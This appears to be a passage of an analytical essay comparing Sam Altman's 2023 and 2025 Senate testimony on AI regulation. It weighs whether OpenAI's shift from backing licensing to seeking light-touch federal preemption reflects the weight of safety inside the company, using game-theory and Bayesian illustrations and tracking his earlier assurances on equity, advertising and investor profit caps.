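Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, asked Altman what a patchwork of state rules would do to American competitiveness. He said it would be "quite bad". He found it hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", and said some states had dozens of bills pending. When Lummis asked whether anyone disagreed, none of the witnesses did. Intrator added that a company might spend enormous sums on a data center and then be unable to use it fully because of a new state law.

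Companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere, as Smith had said they do with European privacy law, so OpenAI would probably not make a different version of ChatGPT for each state. That makes a patchwork of state laws less costly than Altman suggested, but it also means legislators in one large state can set the rules for the whole country, which is a reasonable argument for a federal law.

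The wish to avoid fifty sets of state rules is a reason for a single federal framework, whether strict or light. A national licensing agency of the kind Altman described in 2023 could also replace the state rules, if Congress wrote the law that way. In 2025 he asked for a single framework and a light touch together, and no senator asked him whether he would still want the single framework if it were strict.

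Cruz's last question was whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" before states could pass comprehensive AI laws, or some form of federal preemption. The term is also used in commercial spaceflight, where Congress has largely barred federal rules to protect passengers since 2004 so that the industry can gain experience first. Cruz's proposal would restrict states rather than federal regulators. Altman said he was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but that one federal approach with a light touch and an even playing field "sounds great to me".

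He had endorsed the second half of the question, preemption, which can replace state rules with federal ones, whereas a learning period can remove state rules without replacing them. Within days, the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a moratorium on state rules, with no federal rules to replace them, into its budget proposal. As Mowshowitz quoted it, no state could enforce any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years, with some exceptions for laws that promote AI. The Senate later removed the provision. Altman's answer doesn't amount to support for that text, which he had not seen, but he didn't object to the idea of a learning period either.

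Smith answered the same question more specifically, saying the federal government should lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews". His position had also moved since 2023, and earlier in the hearing he had warned against pre-approval requirements. The two remarks are compatible, since a review need not include a veto, but Smith was the only witness to suggest that the government might examine models before their release.

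### The answers that headlines left out

Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough for now. Altman said no, and that "some policy is good". But he said that as he had "learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that policy could go too far, with really bad consequences. This was the only time that day that he explained a change of mind. He didn't say what he had learned. He might have meant foreign competition, how legislatures work, or how rules affect a company once it has hundreds of millions of users.

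He then said that people want to trust a product the way they trust an airplane, without doing the safety testing themselves. He joked that it might be a bad time for that comparison, but Schatz called it excellent. The comparison is awkward for an opponent of prior approval, because the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner's design before it can carry passengers. Altman had also listed air travel in June 2023 among the industries where licenses are common.

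Klobuchar and John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, had written a bill on the riskiest uses of AI outside defense. She asked whether a risk-based approach was the best way to create guardrails without stifling innovation, and Altman said the approach made "a lot of sense". He was endorsing a principle that almost everyone in the debate shares, not the bill itself. The European Union calls its AI Act risk-based, and Altman's licensing proposal was risk-based too.

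John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, asked whether independent evaluations, "done voluntarily" by qualified people, could help validate a company's internal tests. Altman said that outside testers and red teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, were "a critical part of that process" and had found many things to improve. In writing, he also praised OpenAI's work with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that studied national security risks from AI, as a good model for "a voluntary partnership". He supported outside testing, as he had in 2023. But a company can ignore the results of a voluntary test and release the model anyway, which his earlier proposal would not have allowed.

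Voluntary commitments can also weaken when the government changes. Schatz asked in writing whether OpenAI still kept the commitments it had made under the Biden administration. Altman replied that the company "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent AI, but did not explicitly say that it still kept them. He was firmer about a set of international commitments from a May 2024 summit in Seoul, saying OpenAI remained committed to fulfilling them.

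Near the end of the hearing, John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked about the singularity, the point at which AI starts to improve itself faster than people can follow. Altman said he was incredibly excited but also cautious, and that he felt small next to it. He said AI tools would start helping to create their successors, and people had to approach this "with humility and some caution". This was the closest he came to discussing the dangers that had led him to ask for licenses. Mowshowitz counted almost no mentions of catastrophic risk in the hearing and none of human extinction. One of the few mentions of catastrophic risk came from Smith, who said export rules should stop people from using a model to make biological or nuclear weapons.

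Roger Wicker, a Republican from Mississippi, also questioned Altman in writing. He noted that Altman expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and asked whether such persuasion should be illegal. Persuasion was one of the two capabilities Altman had named in 2023 when Ossoff asked him what should trigger a license. In 2025 he replied that OpenAI's systems had robust guardrails and that the company designed its models not to "have an agenda", but he didn't say whether such persuasion should be illegal.

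### The written statement

Altman (2025) proposed no regulation in *Testimony of Sam Altman* and did not use the word "regulation". He devoted most of the four pages to the benefits of AI and the infrastructure it needed.

He also wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. In 2023 he had told Hirono that licensing was for models approaching AGI, and that reaching that point might take a long time. By 2025 he expected AGI in less than four years, but he no longer suggested any rules for it.

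Altman cited three trends in his case for infrastructure, concluding that "infrastructure is destiny". He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same amount. If one gain takes ten times the resources, two take a hundred times. He thought the expense was worthwhile because the value to society of each further gain grows even faster. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the time it takes computers to beat people on a new test has shrunk from 20 years to one or two.

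The same trends have consequences for safety that he left out. If the price of an AI capability falls tenfold a year, a dangerous capability that only a large company can afford today will cost a thousandth as much in three years. A government that wanted to control it would have to act early, while few people had it.

Altman said that AGI had to be safe and would bring new risks. He wrote that OpenAI tests its models "relentlessly" for weaknesses and leads the industry in transparency, and he promised "common-sense restrictions to prevent harm" in its products. OpenAI would take these measures itself. He wanted the country to take "concrete steps" to ensure that AI built on democratic values prevailed over an authoritarian version.

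### The argument from China

The rivalry with China was Altman's main reason for wanting a light touch. He and Smith built up the argument over several answers, and it comes to this:

1. The United States is ahead of China in AI, but not by much.
2. A country gains influence through AI when the rest of the world adopts its products.
3. Rules that delay American products drive people toward other countries' products.
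4. The United States should therefore not require approval before release.

The claim about the lead is plausible, though Altman said the lead was very hard to measure. Schmitt estimated that China was two to six months behind in language models and perhaps a couple of years behind in chips. A review would shorten the lead that customers see by at most the length of the review. A one-month review would leave at least five months of a six-month lead, but a six-month review could eliminate it. Review need not slow research, because a company can work on its next model while a regulator examines the last one. The effect therefore depends largely on how long approval would take, which nobody at the hearing discussed. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, so a regulator working alongside the company might have added little delay.

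China also has a form of prior approval. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the country's internet regulator before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public. Officials care mainly about political content, and the rules do little to stop foreigners from downloading a Chinese model and running it themselves. Still, DeepSeek and its rivals caught up under this system, so prior approval is not always disastrous for a country's AI industry.

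Smith argued that the country whose technology the rest of the world used most would win, and said that 78 percent of people live outside China and the United States. He pointed to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, which had become very hard to replace once countries had built their networks with it. Altman agreed, and said America drew influence from the popularity of the iPhone and Google. He added that companies improve their products by watching how people use them, which gives the leader an advantage that rivals cannot copy with good chips and models alone. He admitted he was "talking my book a little bit", meaning the argument suited his business.

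Chatbots are much easier to replace than a telephone network, as Altman himself pointed out. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat from Delaware, asked him in writing about customers getting stuck with one supplier. He answered that businesses typically use models from several developers, which reduces the risk. If so, a customer who picks a Chinese model can later switch to a better American one. Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, asked whether countries that build on American chips would go on to use American applications. Altman thought building on the chips made this only "marginally more likely".

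Altman did not say how many users OpenAI had lost by launching late in Europe. Companies can lose customers through delays, but also through a reputation for unsafe products. In his written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, Smith said that countries would use American AI "only if they can trust it". A credible government review might help build that trust, as approval by American regulators helps companies sell drugs and aircraft abroad.

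Mowshowitz raised a deeper objection, that the witnesses had chosen the wrong race. "But race to what? Market share", he wrote, and he thought they had confused their companies' sales with the national interest. Adoption, capability and safety can each call for different policies. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued a rule limiting how many advanced chips many countries could buy. Altman welcomed its removal and said the goal should be "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion". Selling more chips abroad helps American products spread, but it also gives other countries more of the computing power that keeps the United States ahead. Altman proposed training the most important models at home and letting partner countries run them. He could also have argued that more customers bring in more money for research, so a lead in adoption helps pay for a lead in capability. Neither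 reply has much to do with safety, because a popular model can still be dangerous.

Even if the claims about the lead, adoption and delay are correct, they show only that prior approval has drawbacks. To conclude that Congress should reject it, the senators also needed to know how much harm it might prevent. In 2023 Altman had called such harm his worst fear. In 2025 he wrote that the good from AI would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". That may well be true overall, but new drugs and airplanes also do far more good than harm, and people still want them reviewed for safety.

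## What testimony can show about decisions inside a company

A chief executive can change what he tells Congress without his company changing anything it does. To conclude from the 2025 hearing that safety had lost ground inside OpenAI, a reader needs five premises:

1. Altman's position on regulation changed between May 2023 and May 2025.
2. The difference in audience does not explain the change.
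3. His 2023 call for licensing expressed real concern about safety.
4. What OpenAI did outside the hearings matched what Altman said in them.
5. A company's public positions move with the weight that safety arguments carry inside it.

The conclusion is that this weight fell.

### Where the argument could fail

Altman's position may not have changed much between 2023 and 2025 if the senators were asking about different things, since licensing a few future models is different from requiring government approval for AI in general. If he would have given his 2025 answers in 2023 to a chairman like Cruz, the audience explains the change. His call for licensing is poor evidence of concern about safety if OpenAI stood to gain from licenses regardless of how safe its models were. If OpenAI's lobbyists were seeking weaker rules while Altman asked senators for stronger ones, the company's real position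 may have stayed the same even though his testimony changed.

Outsiders can see OpenAI's public positions but rarely its internal decisions, so the hardest premise to check is that the positions reflect how much weight the company gives safety in those decisions. That premise would be false if OpenAI had argued against regulation while holding back its own products for safety reasons, or had asked for regulation while overruling its safety staff.

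A reader can find all five premises plausible and still have little reason to accept the conclusion. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is invented, and the premises are not really independent, since anyone who doubts that the 2023 call for regulation was sincere will also expect the lobbying not to match it. The conclusion could also be true even if the argument fails, because safety arguments might have lost influence at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to Altman's views on regulation.

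### What "weight" means

The weight of safety arguments in a company is how often and how much they change its decisions when safety conflicts with speed, revenue or competition, regardless of what its leaders believe.

A chief executive can sincerely fear that AI will kill a great many people and still give safety arguments no weight in his launch decisions. Suppose he talks about this fear in interviews and employs 200 safety researchers. Over five years they ask him 20 times to postpone a launch, and he launches on schedule every time. He need not be a hypocrite, because he may believe that the world is safer if his company stays ahead of a careless rival. Safety arguments would have more weight at a company whose chief executive finds talk of catastrophe silly but postpones five launches out of 20 because the company's lawyers worry about accidents.

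The number of safety staff can mislead in the same way. A team of ten with a veto could change more decisions than a team of 200 without one. Researchers who train a chatbot to refuse abusive requests are doing safety work, but they are also making a product that businesses will buy, and they may have no power to stop a release.

Counting delays has problems too. If nobody objected to a launch, the fact that it happened on time doesn't show how much influence safety arguments have. A company may also change its decision without a delay, by removing a risky feature and keeping the launch date. Staff who expect to lose may stop objecting, so visible conflicts may become rare when safety arguments have the least influence. Outsiders also see a skewed sample, because companies publicize the delays they are proud of and employees who lost an argument may resign and talk about it.

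### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is sincere. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model, in which a sender who knows more than the receiver sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, the sender divides the possible truths into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in.

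Suppose a company knows how dangerous its next model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a senator knows only that every value is equally likely. The senator wants rules as strict as the danger warrants, while the company wants them 0.1 less strict. If the senator believed exact reports, the company would understate the danger, so the senator cannot trust them.

The senator can believe a vaguer report. On a scale from 0 to 1, the company says "high" if the danger is above 0.7 and "low" if it is below. The senator then sets rules at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.85 for "high" and 0.35 for "low". When the danger is exactly 0.7, the company would like rules of 0.6, which is equally far from both. Above 0.7 it prefers the stricter rules and below 0.7 the laxer ones, so it has no reason to lie.

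The dividing line rises as the company's preferences move further from the senator's. Once the company wants rules 0.25 less strict than the danger warrants, the line reaches 1, and the company would say "low" whatever the danger. Game theorists call such uninformative messages babbling. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when the two sides want the same thing, but talk is no better than babbling when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

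In the example, "high" is more useful than "low" because it narrows the danger to the top 30% of the scale, while "low" only narrows it to the bottom 70%. By the same reasoning, Altman's 2023 request for licenses is better evidence of what OpenAI believed than his 2025 request for light-touch regulation, but only if licensing went against the company's interests.

How often a witness mentions safety is also weak evidence of a company's decisions. Fortune contrasted the near absence of AI safety from Altman's 2025 testimony with dozens of mentions in 2023. The difference in posture is real, but mentioning safety is as easy as endorsing a policy, and the senators' questions largely determine what a witness talks about.

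### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an action can be convincing when words are not. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. A degree teaches nothing useful in this example, and getting one takes effort equivalent to 0.75 in pay for the able worker and 1.5 for the less able one. If employers pay graduates 2 and everyone else 1, a degree raises a worker's pay by 1, which makes it worthwhile only for the able worker. Employers can then trust the degree as a sign of ability, because a less able worker would need to put in more effort than the extra pay is worth.

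Postponing a profitable launch can work in the same way. If three months of extra testing would cost any company $300 million in lost sales, a company that values preventing accidents at $500 million will wait, and one that values it at $50 million will not. Observers who see the delay can learn how much the company values safety in a way they couldn't from any speech, provided they know that safety was the reason. Companies also postpone products because they are short of chips or because the product doesn't work yet.

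Altman risked little by what he said at either hearing. In 2023 several senators already favored licensing, and in 2025 Cruz had all but stated the answer he wanted. Asking Cruz for a licensing agency would have been much stronger evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because Altman would have lost political goodwill that the company needed for its data centers.

### What the law can punish

Lying about a fact is riskier for a witness than misstating a preference. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats two traditions in the economics of communication as the ends of a continuum. Speakers can lie freely in one, while in the other listeners can verify what they hear, so speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. A Senate witness can give one answer that falls at one end and a next answer that falls at the other.

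The law on false statements matters mostly for answers that someone can verify. A prosecutor must prove that a statement was false, that the witness knew it was false, and that it was material, meaning it could have influenced the committee. Altman's claim that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 is easy to check against emails and test logs. His statement that he would create a licensing agency was false only if he didn't favor one at the time, and proving that would take something like a private message in which he admitted it. Changing his mind later would not make the earlier statement a lie. When he called prior approval "disastrous", he was predicting the effects of a policy that Congress had not adopted.

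Even when testifying about facts, a witness can mislead without committing perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked the film producer Samuel Bronston, under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one, which was true, but didn't mention that he had had one himself. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction, holding that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads, because the questioner can ask a follow-up question. A senator with seven minutes for questions may not have time to ask one.

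### Four explanations of the same testimony

At least four accounts of OpenAI fit what Altman said in 2025, and they make different predictions about everything else.

| Explanation | Decisions around 2023 | Decisions by 2025 and after | Policy positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weight of safety arguments fell | Safety concerns sometimes change decisions at real cost | Similar concerns rarely do | The company resists binding safety rules it once accepted, in private as well as in public |
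| The weight was low all along | Safety concerns rarely change costly decisions | They still rarely do | The company's lobbyists were already resisting binding rules in 2023 |
| The weight held, but Altman changed his mind about licensing | Safety concerns sometimes change decisions at real cost | They still do | The company backs other binding safety rules, even unpopular ones |
| The weight held, but politics and rivals made the old position expensive | Safety concerns sometimes change decisions at real cost | They still do | Support for strict rules returns when it becomes cheaper |

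Evidence from 2025 alone cannot show whether OpenAI had come to give safety less weight or had always given it little. That depends on what the company did around 2023, when it was saying what safety advocates wanted to hear. To tell whether Altman changed his mind or was being politically cautious, one would look for rules he supported despite some disadvantage to himself or OpenAI. Someone who has lost faith in licensing but still worries about catastrophe should want a replacement, such as mandatory outside tests or strict liability, while someone keeping quiet for political reasons may avoid the subject until the politics change.

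The explanations can overlap. Altman told Schatz that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He may have meant it and also found the belief convenient in Washington in 2025. Safety arguments may also have lost influence over launch decisions but kept it over security decisions.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how little the 2025 testimony may be worth. All the probabilities here are invented. An observer starts out thinking it 50% likely that safety arguments weigh heavily at OpenAI. She thinks a company where they do would still have given light-touch testimony in 2025 with probability 0.7, and a company where they don't would have given it with probability 0.9. After the hearing, her estimate is:

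(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.35 / 0.80 ≈ 44%

She has hardly moved. Another observer also starts at 50% but uses probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.50 = 20%

They heard the same testimony but disagree about how freely a company that took safety seriously could have spoken. If such a company would have feared losing the White House's support or falling behind China, 0.7 is reasonable. If it could easily have asked for stricter rules, 0.2 is more reasonable.

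For the word "disastrous" alone, 0.7 seems more accurate, because Cruz's question was broad and easy to agree with. Altman's failure to name any safety duty for frontier developers is somewhat stronger evidence. He could have opposed prior approval and still asked Congress to make them report serious accidents, for example. If a company that took safety seriously would have left out such duties with probability 0.5, and another company with probability 0.8, the estimated probability that OpenAI took safety seriously falls from 50% to about 38%.

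Applying the rule again for every similar answer would be a mistake, because Altman gave his answers on the same day, to the same committee and for much the same reasons. The tenth answer therefore adds almost no evidence to the first. Applying the rule to ten light-touch answers, each with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, would wrongly lower the estimate to about 7%.

The calculation also estimates how much weight safety had in 2025, not whether that weight had fallen since 2023. A figure of 44% indicates a fall only if the 2023 figure was higher, and the main public evidence in 2023 was testimony that required just as little sacrifice from Altman.

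### Three other assurances from 2023

In 2023, Altman also gave the senators three financial reasons to trust OpenAI: he owned no part of the company, it did not depend on advertising, and a nonprofit governed it while investors' profits were capped. Whether these arrangements lasted is a rough check on how well his testimony predicted what came later. Three is a small sample, and people remember these assurances partly because of what happened to them, so they probably make his record look worse than it was.

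Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied, "I have no equity in OpenAI", according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. He said he was paid enough for health insurance and did the job because he loved it.

Elon Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that at the trial in May 2026, Altman confirmed that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the Senate. According to Tech Brew, Altman's lawyers then accused Molo in a legal brief of making "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

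Altman's answer to Kennedy was accurate about shares he held directly but omitted his indirect interest through Y Combinator. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that by October 2026 he was describing that interest as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure". He still had no direct equity, and had come to think that refusing it was a mistake because people found the refusal strange and trusted him less. If the interest is as small as he says, the omission makes little difference to what we can conclude about his motives. But the omission was put before a jury only three years later, during cross-examination, even though this is the kind of factual claim that outsiders can check most easily.

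Ossoff warned Altman in 2023 that companies whose revenue depends on screen time tend to design products that hold people's attention, including children's. Altman answered that OpenAI was "not an advertising based model" and was not trying to get people to use its products more and more. Minutes later, Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run ads. "I wouldn't say never," Altman said. He said he liked subscriptions, but ads might be the only way to reach some people OpenAI wanted to serve.

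ChatGPT began showing ads in early 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, called advertising "one pillar" of the business, and said it helped keep a free version available. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published that October, put the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. In early December, chief financial officer Sarah Friar gave an annual rate of $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure followed a Cyber Monday spike, so it may overstate a normal month.

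Altman's answer to Ossoff was true in 2023, and he broke no promise when OpenAI later ran ads. The reason he gave Booker for possibly running them is close to the one OpenAI later gave. But Ossoff was worried about incentives, and Altman reassured him with a fact about the business that the company was free to change. His answer to Booker was a better guide to whether OpenAI would run ads than his answer to Ossoff, which would have led to a bad forecast.

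Booker praised Altman in 2023 for having "even capped the VC people", referring to the profit caps on OpenAI's venture capital investors. The nonprofit still has control, but the caps are gone.

Altman once gave a reason for limiting what investors could receive. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the restructuring, quotes him as saying in 2020 that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". A light cone is everything that can ever be reached from here. He thought it was "for sure not okay" for one group of investors to own that. The conversion of October 2025 removed the limit.

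Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester had asked about the change at the 2025 hearing. In the exchange her office published as *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025), Altman said, "We never planned to have the nonprofit convert into anything." He said the new structure would let OpenAI raise the capital it needed and still keep to its mission. He did not mention the caps, and his answer did not quite address control, which the nonprofit would have lost under the original plan while continuing to exist.

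He also told her he hoped it might someday be the best-resourced nonprofit in the world, and by the end of 2025 it nearly was. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It was the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025.

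*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) explains that a special Class N share lets the foundation control the company's board even if it sells its entire 26% stake. It is less clear how much this control matters in practice, because nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury in Musk's case challenging OpenAI's change of direction sided with OpenAI, and that the judge dismissed his claims.

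Altman has since renewed the assurance. Dina reported that he told Vanity Fair in September 2026 that the nonprofit would still govern OpenAI after it sold shares to the public, and that the mission would come first even if the share price fell a lot. OpenAI gives up nothing by saying this while it has no public shareholders. The assurance would be more credible if the company gave up profits for its mission and let the share price fall.

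Nonprofit control of OpenAI lasted partly because people outside the company could defend it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have legal authority over charities' assets, and OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control after talks with both offices. But they let the company drop its caps on investors' returns.

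## How much of the change was position and how much was audience

Two testimonies by the same person can differ in the rule he supports, the subject he stresses or the question he is answering, but only a difference in the rule is a change of position. A witness who talks about power plants because a senator asked about electricity hasn't changed his position on licenses.

Press coverage of the 2025 hearing tended to mix the change in Altman's position with the change in his audience. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI*, wrote that Altman met little pushback over his "change of heart about regulation" and that lawmakers in 2023 had mainly been concerned with safety and regulation. If the senators' concerns explain the difference in his answers, Altman may not have changed his position.

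### Similar questions, two years apart

The best test is to compare his answers to similar questions. Some of the pairs below are closer than others.

| Question in 2023 | Question in 2025 | Altman's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham: should these tools need a license, and an agency to oversee them? | Cruz: how harmful would "heavy-handed" prior approval be? | 2023: yes to both. 2025: "disastrous" | Contradictory |
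| Blumenthal: should independent labs publish scorecards on models? | Hickenlooper: could voluntary outside evaluations help? | 2023: a great idea. 2025: a critical part of testing | Compatible |
| Kennedy: which two or three reforms would you make? | Sullivan: what do you need from government to keep the lead? | 2023: an agency, safety tests and audits. 2025: infrastructure, chips, talent, a light touch | Not comparable |
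| Durbin: did it turn out well to leave online platforms alone? | Moreno: did the internet age protect children well? | 2023: no. 2025: not particularly | Compatible |
| Ossoff: how are you thinking about children's use of ChatGPT? | Moreno: what can we do to protect children? | Both years: stricter limits than adults alone would need | Compatible |
| Klobuchar: what will you do about election misinformation? | Schmitt: how do we avoid European-style censorship? | Both years: AI is different from social media | Compatible |

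Cruz's and Graham's questions were both loaded and equally broad. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating should be licensed" and interrupted as Altman began to say which ones. Based on these two exchanges alone, Altman may always have wanted licenses for a few very powerful models and no approval process for anything else. His answers count as contradictory because he had told an interviewer a month before the 2025 hearing that he no longer supported the agency.

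Comparing Altman's exchanges with Blumenthal and Hickenlooper can't show much change in his position, because neither senator asked whether the law should require outside testing. Hickenlooper specified that the testing would be "done voluntarily". Altman raised compulsory audits himself in 2023, in his answer to Kennedy, but nobody in 2025 asked him whether he still wanted them.

Kennedy and Dan Sullivan, a Republican from Alaska, both asked open questions, but Kennedy wanted rules, while Sullivan wanted to know what would help America "maintain that lead and dominate this space". Someone whose views had not changed would still have given the two senators different lists. But Altman told Sullivan that he wanted a light-touch framework for offering products, although Sullivan had not asked about regulation, and he could as easily have added a safety test for the most powerful models.

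In the other three pairs, his answers hardly changed, although the senators had different politics and different complaints. He told Ossoff, a Democrat, that OpenAI blocked some things it would allow if it knew only adults were using the product. He told Moreno, a Republican, that OpenAI would be much more permissive with adults if it could reliably tell them from children. When Klobuchar worried about chatbots inventing polling places, Altman said ChatGPT was a "single-player experience" and needed a different response than social media did. When Schmitt worried about governments policing speech, Altman said people used AI "in a sort of one-on-one way", so comparisons with social media could mislead.

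Altman gave both parties the same stock answers about children and social media, so he didn't simply tailor his answers to each senator. But nothing in those answers would have annoyed either Blumenthal or Cruz. Licensing was different, because by 2025 the committee's chairman openly opposed anything like it.

His answers about the internet show how the audience could affect his conclusions without changing his view of the facts. In both years he agreed that the internet had failed in some ways. In 2023 Durbin used those failures to argue for early regulation, and Altman went along with him. In 2025 Altman told Moreno that children had not been well protected, but in the same hearing he asked for the internet's regulatory approach "again", as Cruz had in his opening statement. It is consistent to think that the early internet made the country rich and also harmed children, but which of these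 Altman emphasized depended on whether the senator wanted rules.

### What he wrote before anyone asked a question

Altman's written statements are a partial check on the influence of the senators' questions, because OpenAI prepared them before the senators had asked any. The counts below exclude headings, footnotes and references. The 2023 statement has about 4,460 words and the 2025 statement about 1,340, so the table also gives rates per thousand words. "Safe or safety" excludes "safer" and "safely"; "risk" includes the plural; "regulation" includes "regulations" and "regulatory"; and "license" includes "licensing" but not "licensed content", which refers to training data.

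| Term | 2023 count | 2023 rate | 2025 count | 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or safety | 33 | 7.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Risk | 10 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Regulation | 5 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| License | 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the 2023 rate, a statement of 1,340 words would use "safe" or "safety" about ten times (7.4 × 1.34 ≈ 9.9). The 2025 statement does so once, a difference its length can't explain. By the same calculation, it would use "risk" about three times, "regulation" once or twice and "license" once, so the absence of "license" means little statistically. It is more telling that the 2025 statement proposes no rule under any name.

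The word "safety" appears less often in the 2025 statement mostly because the subject changed. Of its 33 uses in 2023, 20 are in the part of the statement about OpenAI's own safety work, such as its testing of GPT-4 and its protections for children, and only five are in the part about government. A company would naturally describe its precautions at length for a hearing called "Oversight of A.I." and its data centers for one called "Winning the AI Race." Word counts also miss some relevant passages, such as the 2025 statement's promise of restrictions to prevent harm.

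Altman could still choose what to include in his 2025 statement, whatever the hearing's title. He asked for more infrastructure and mentioned the computer he got when he was eight, so he had room for two sentences on what the law should require of the most powerful models. Their omission is better evidence of a change in position than anything he said in reply to Cruz, because no senator had yet steered him. But it is weak evidence, since OpenAI knew Cruz would chair the hearing.

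Neither statement names China. The 2025 statement comes closest when it says that an American-led version of AI must prevail over "an authoritarian one". It also uses the word "democratic" four times, compared with once in the much longer 2023 statement. But the 2023 statement also included a promise to help maintain American leadership, so the theme was not new in 2025.

The emphasis on China in the 2025 hearing came from the senators, though Altman's answers supported their arguments about China. In 2023 he said the word "China" once, when Welch asked him about the dangers of creating an agency. In the 2025 transcript that Lima-Strong introduced, he never says it, though he discusses the Chinese company DeepSeek. Cruz said in his opening statement that America had to beat China, and later asked each witness which country was winning. Lummis put the American lead at about six months, and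 Sullivan asked how to keep it. In his replies, Altman referred to "the rest of the world" and to products made by "somebody else".

### The case for blaming the audience

At each hearing a senior Republican, Graham in 2023 and Cruz in 2025, more or less told Altman what answer he wanted, and Altman gave it. A witness who wanted to get along with senators would have agreed with both men, whatever he privately thought about licensing.

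Party alone can't account for the difference, because Graham was as much a Republican as Cruz. In 2023 senators of both parties were looking for ways to control the technology. Even Hawley, who thought agencies usually end up serving the industries they regulate, wanted to let people sue AI companies instead. In 2025 Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to move quickly. The Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership* quotes her as saying, "Let's allow these people to do what they do best". She wanted standards, but presented them as a way for American companies to win.

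Altman also had something to lose by repeating his old proposal for a licensing agency. Cruz said in his opening statement that some Democrats wanted a testing regime and official guidance on best practices, and that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such ideas. He would presumably have thought much worse of a licensing agency. And no senator in 2025 reminded Altman of the proposal or asked why he had dropped it, not even Klobuchar, who had attended both hearings.

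### What the audience can't explain

Altman had already raised licensing in his 2023 opening statement, so he was not just agreeing with Graham. When Kennedy warned that Congress might regulate badly, Altman could easily have asked for restraint, but he put a licensing agency first on his list of proposals.

Altman's support for an agency was a choice, as the testimony of IBM's Montgomery shows. She faced the same senators on the same morning and turned down the agency Graham proposed, although he pressed her harder than he pressed Altman. Graham responded only with disbelief, and she later gave some ground to Booker.

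Cantwell's question about NIST at the 2025 hearing allows a similar comparison. She had made it fairly clear that she wanted the agency to set standards, but Altman was the only one of the four executives who did not say yes. The other three had heard the same opening statement from Cruz and also had business in Washington.

Altman may have been more worried about Cruz than about Cantwell, but the other executives had the same reason to worry and still agreed with her. When Altman answered Cruz, he moved toward the other executives' position by accepting that government could adopt standards the industry had worked out. He would have had little reason to add that if he had only been trying to please Cruz.

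Of the corporate witnesses in 2023, Altman was more willing than Montgomery to accept new federal powers. In 2025 he was the least enthusiastic of four executives about a federal agency setting standards. If a friendlier climate for deregulation had shifted every company's position equally, he should have remained toward the pro-regulation end. This suggests that some of the change was in his own position, though the comparison is rough because a licensing agency is a much bigger step than voluntary standards and none of the other 2025 witnesses had testified with him in 2023.

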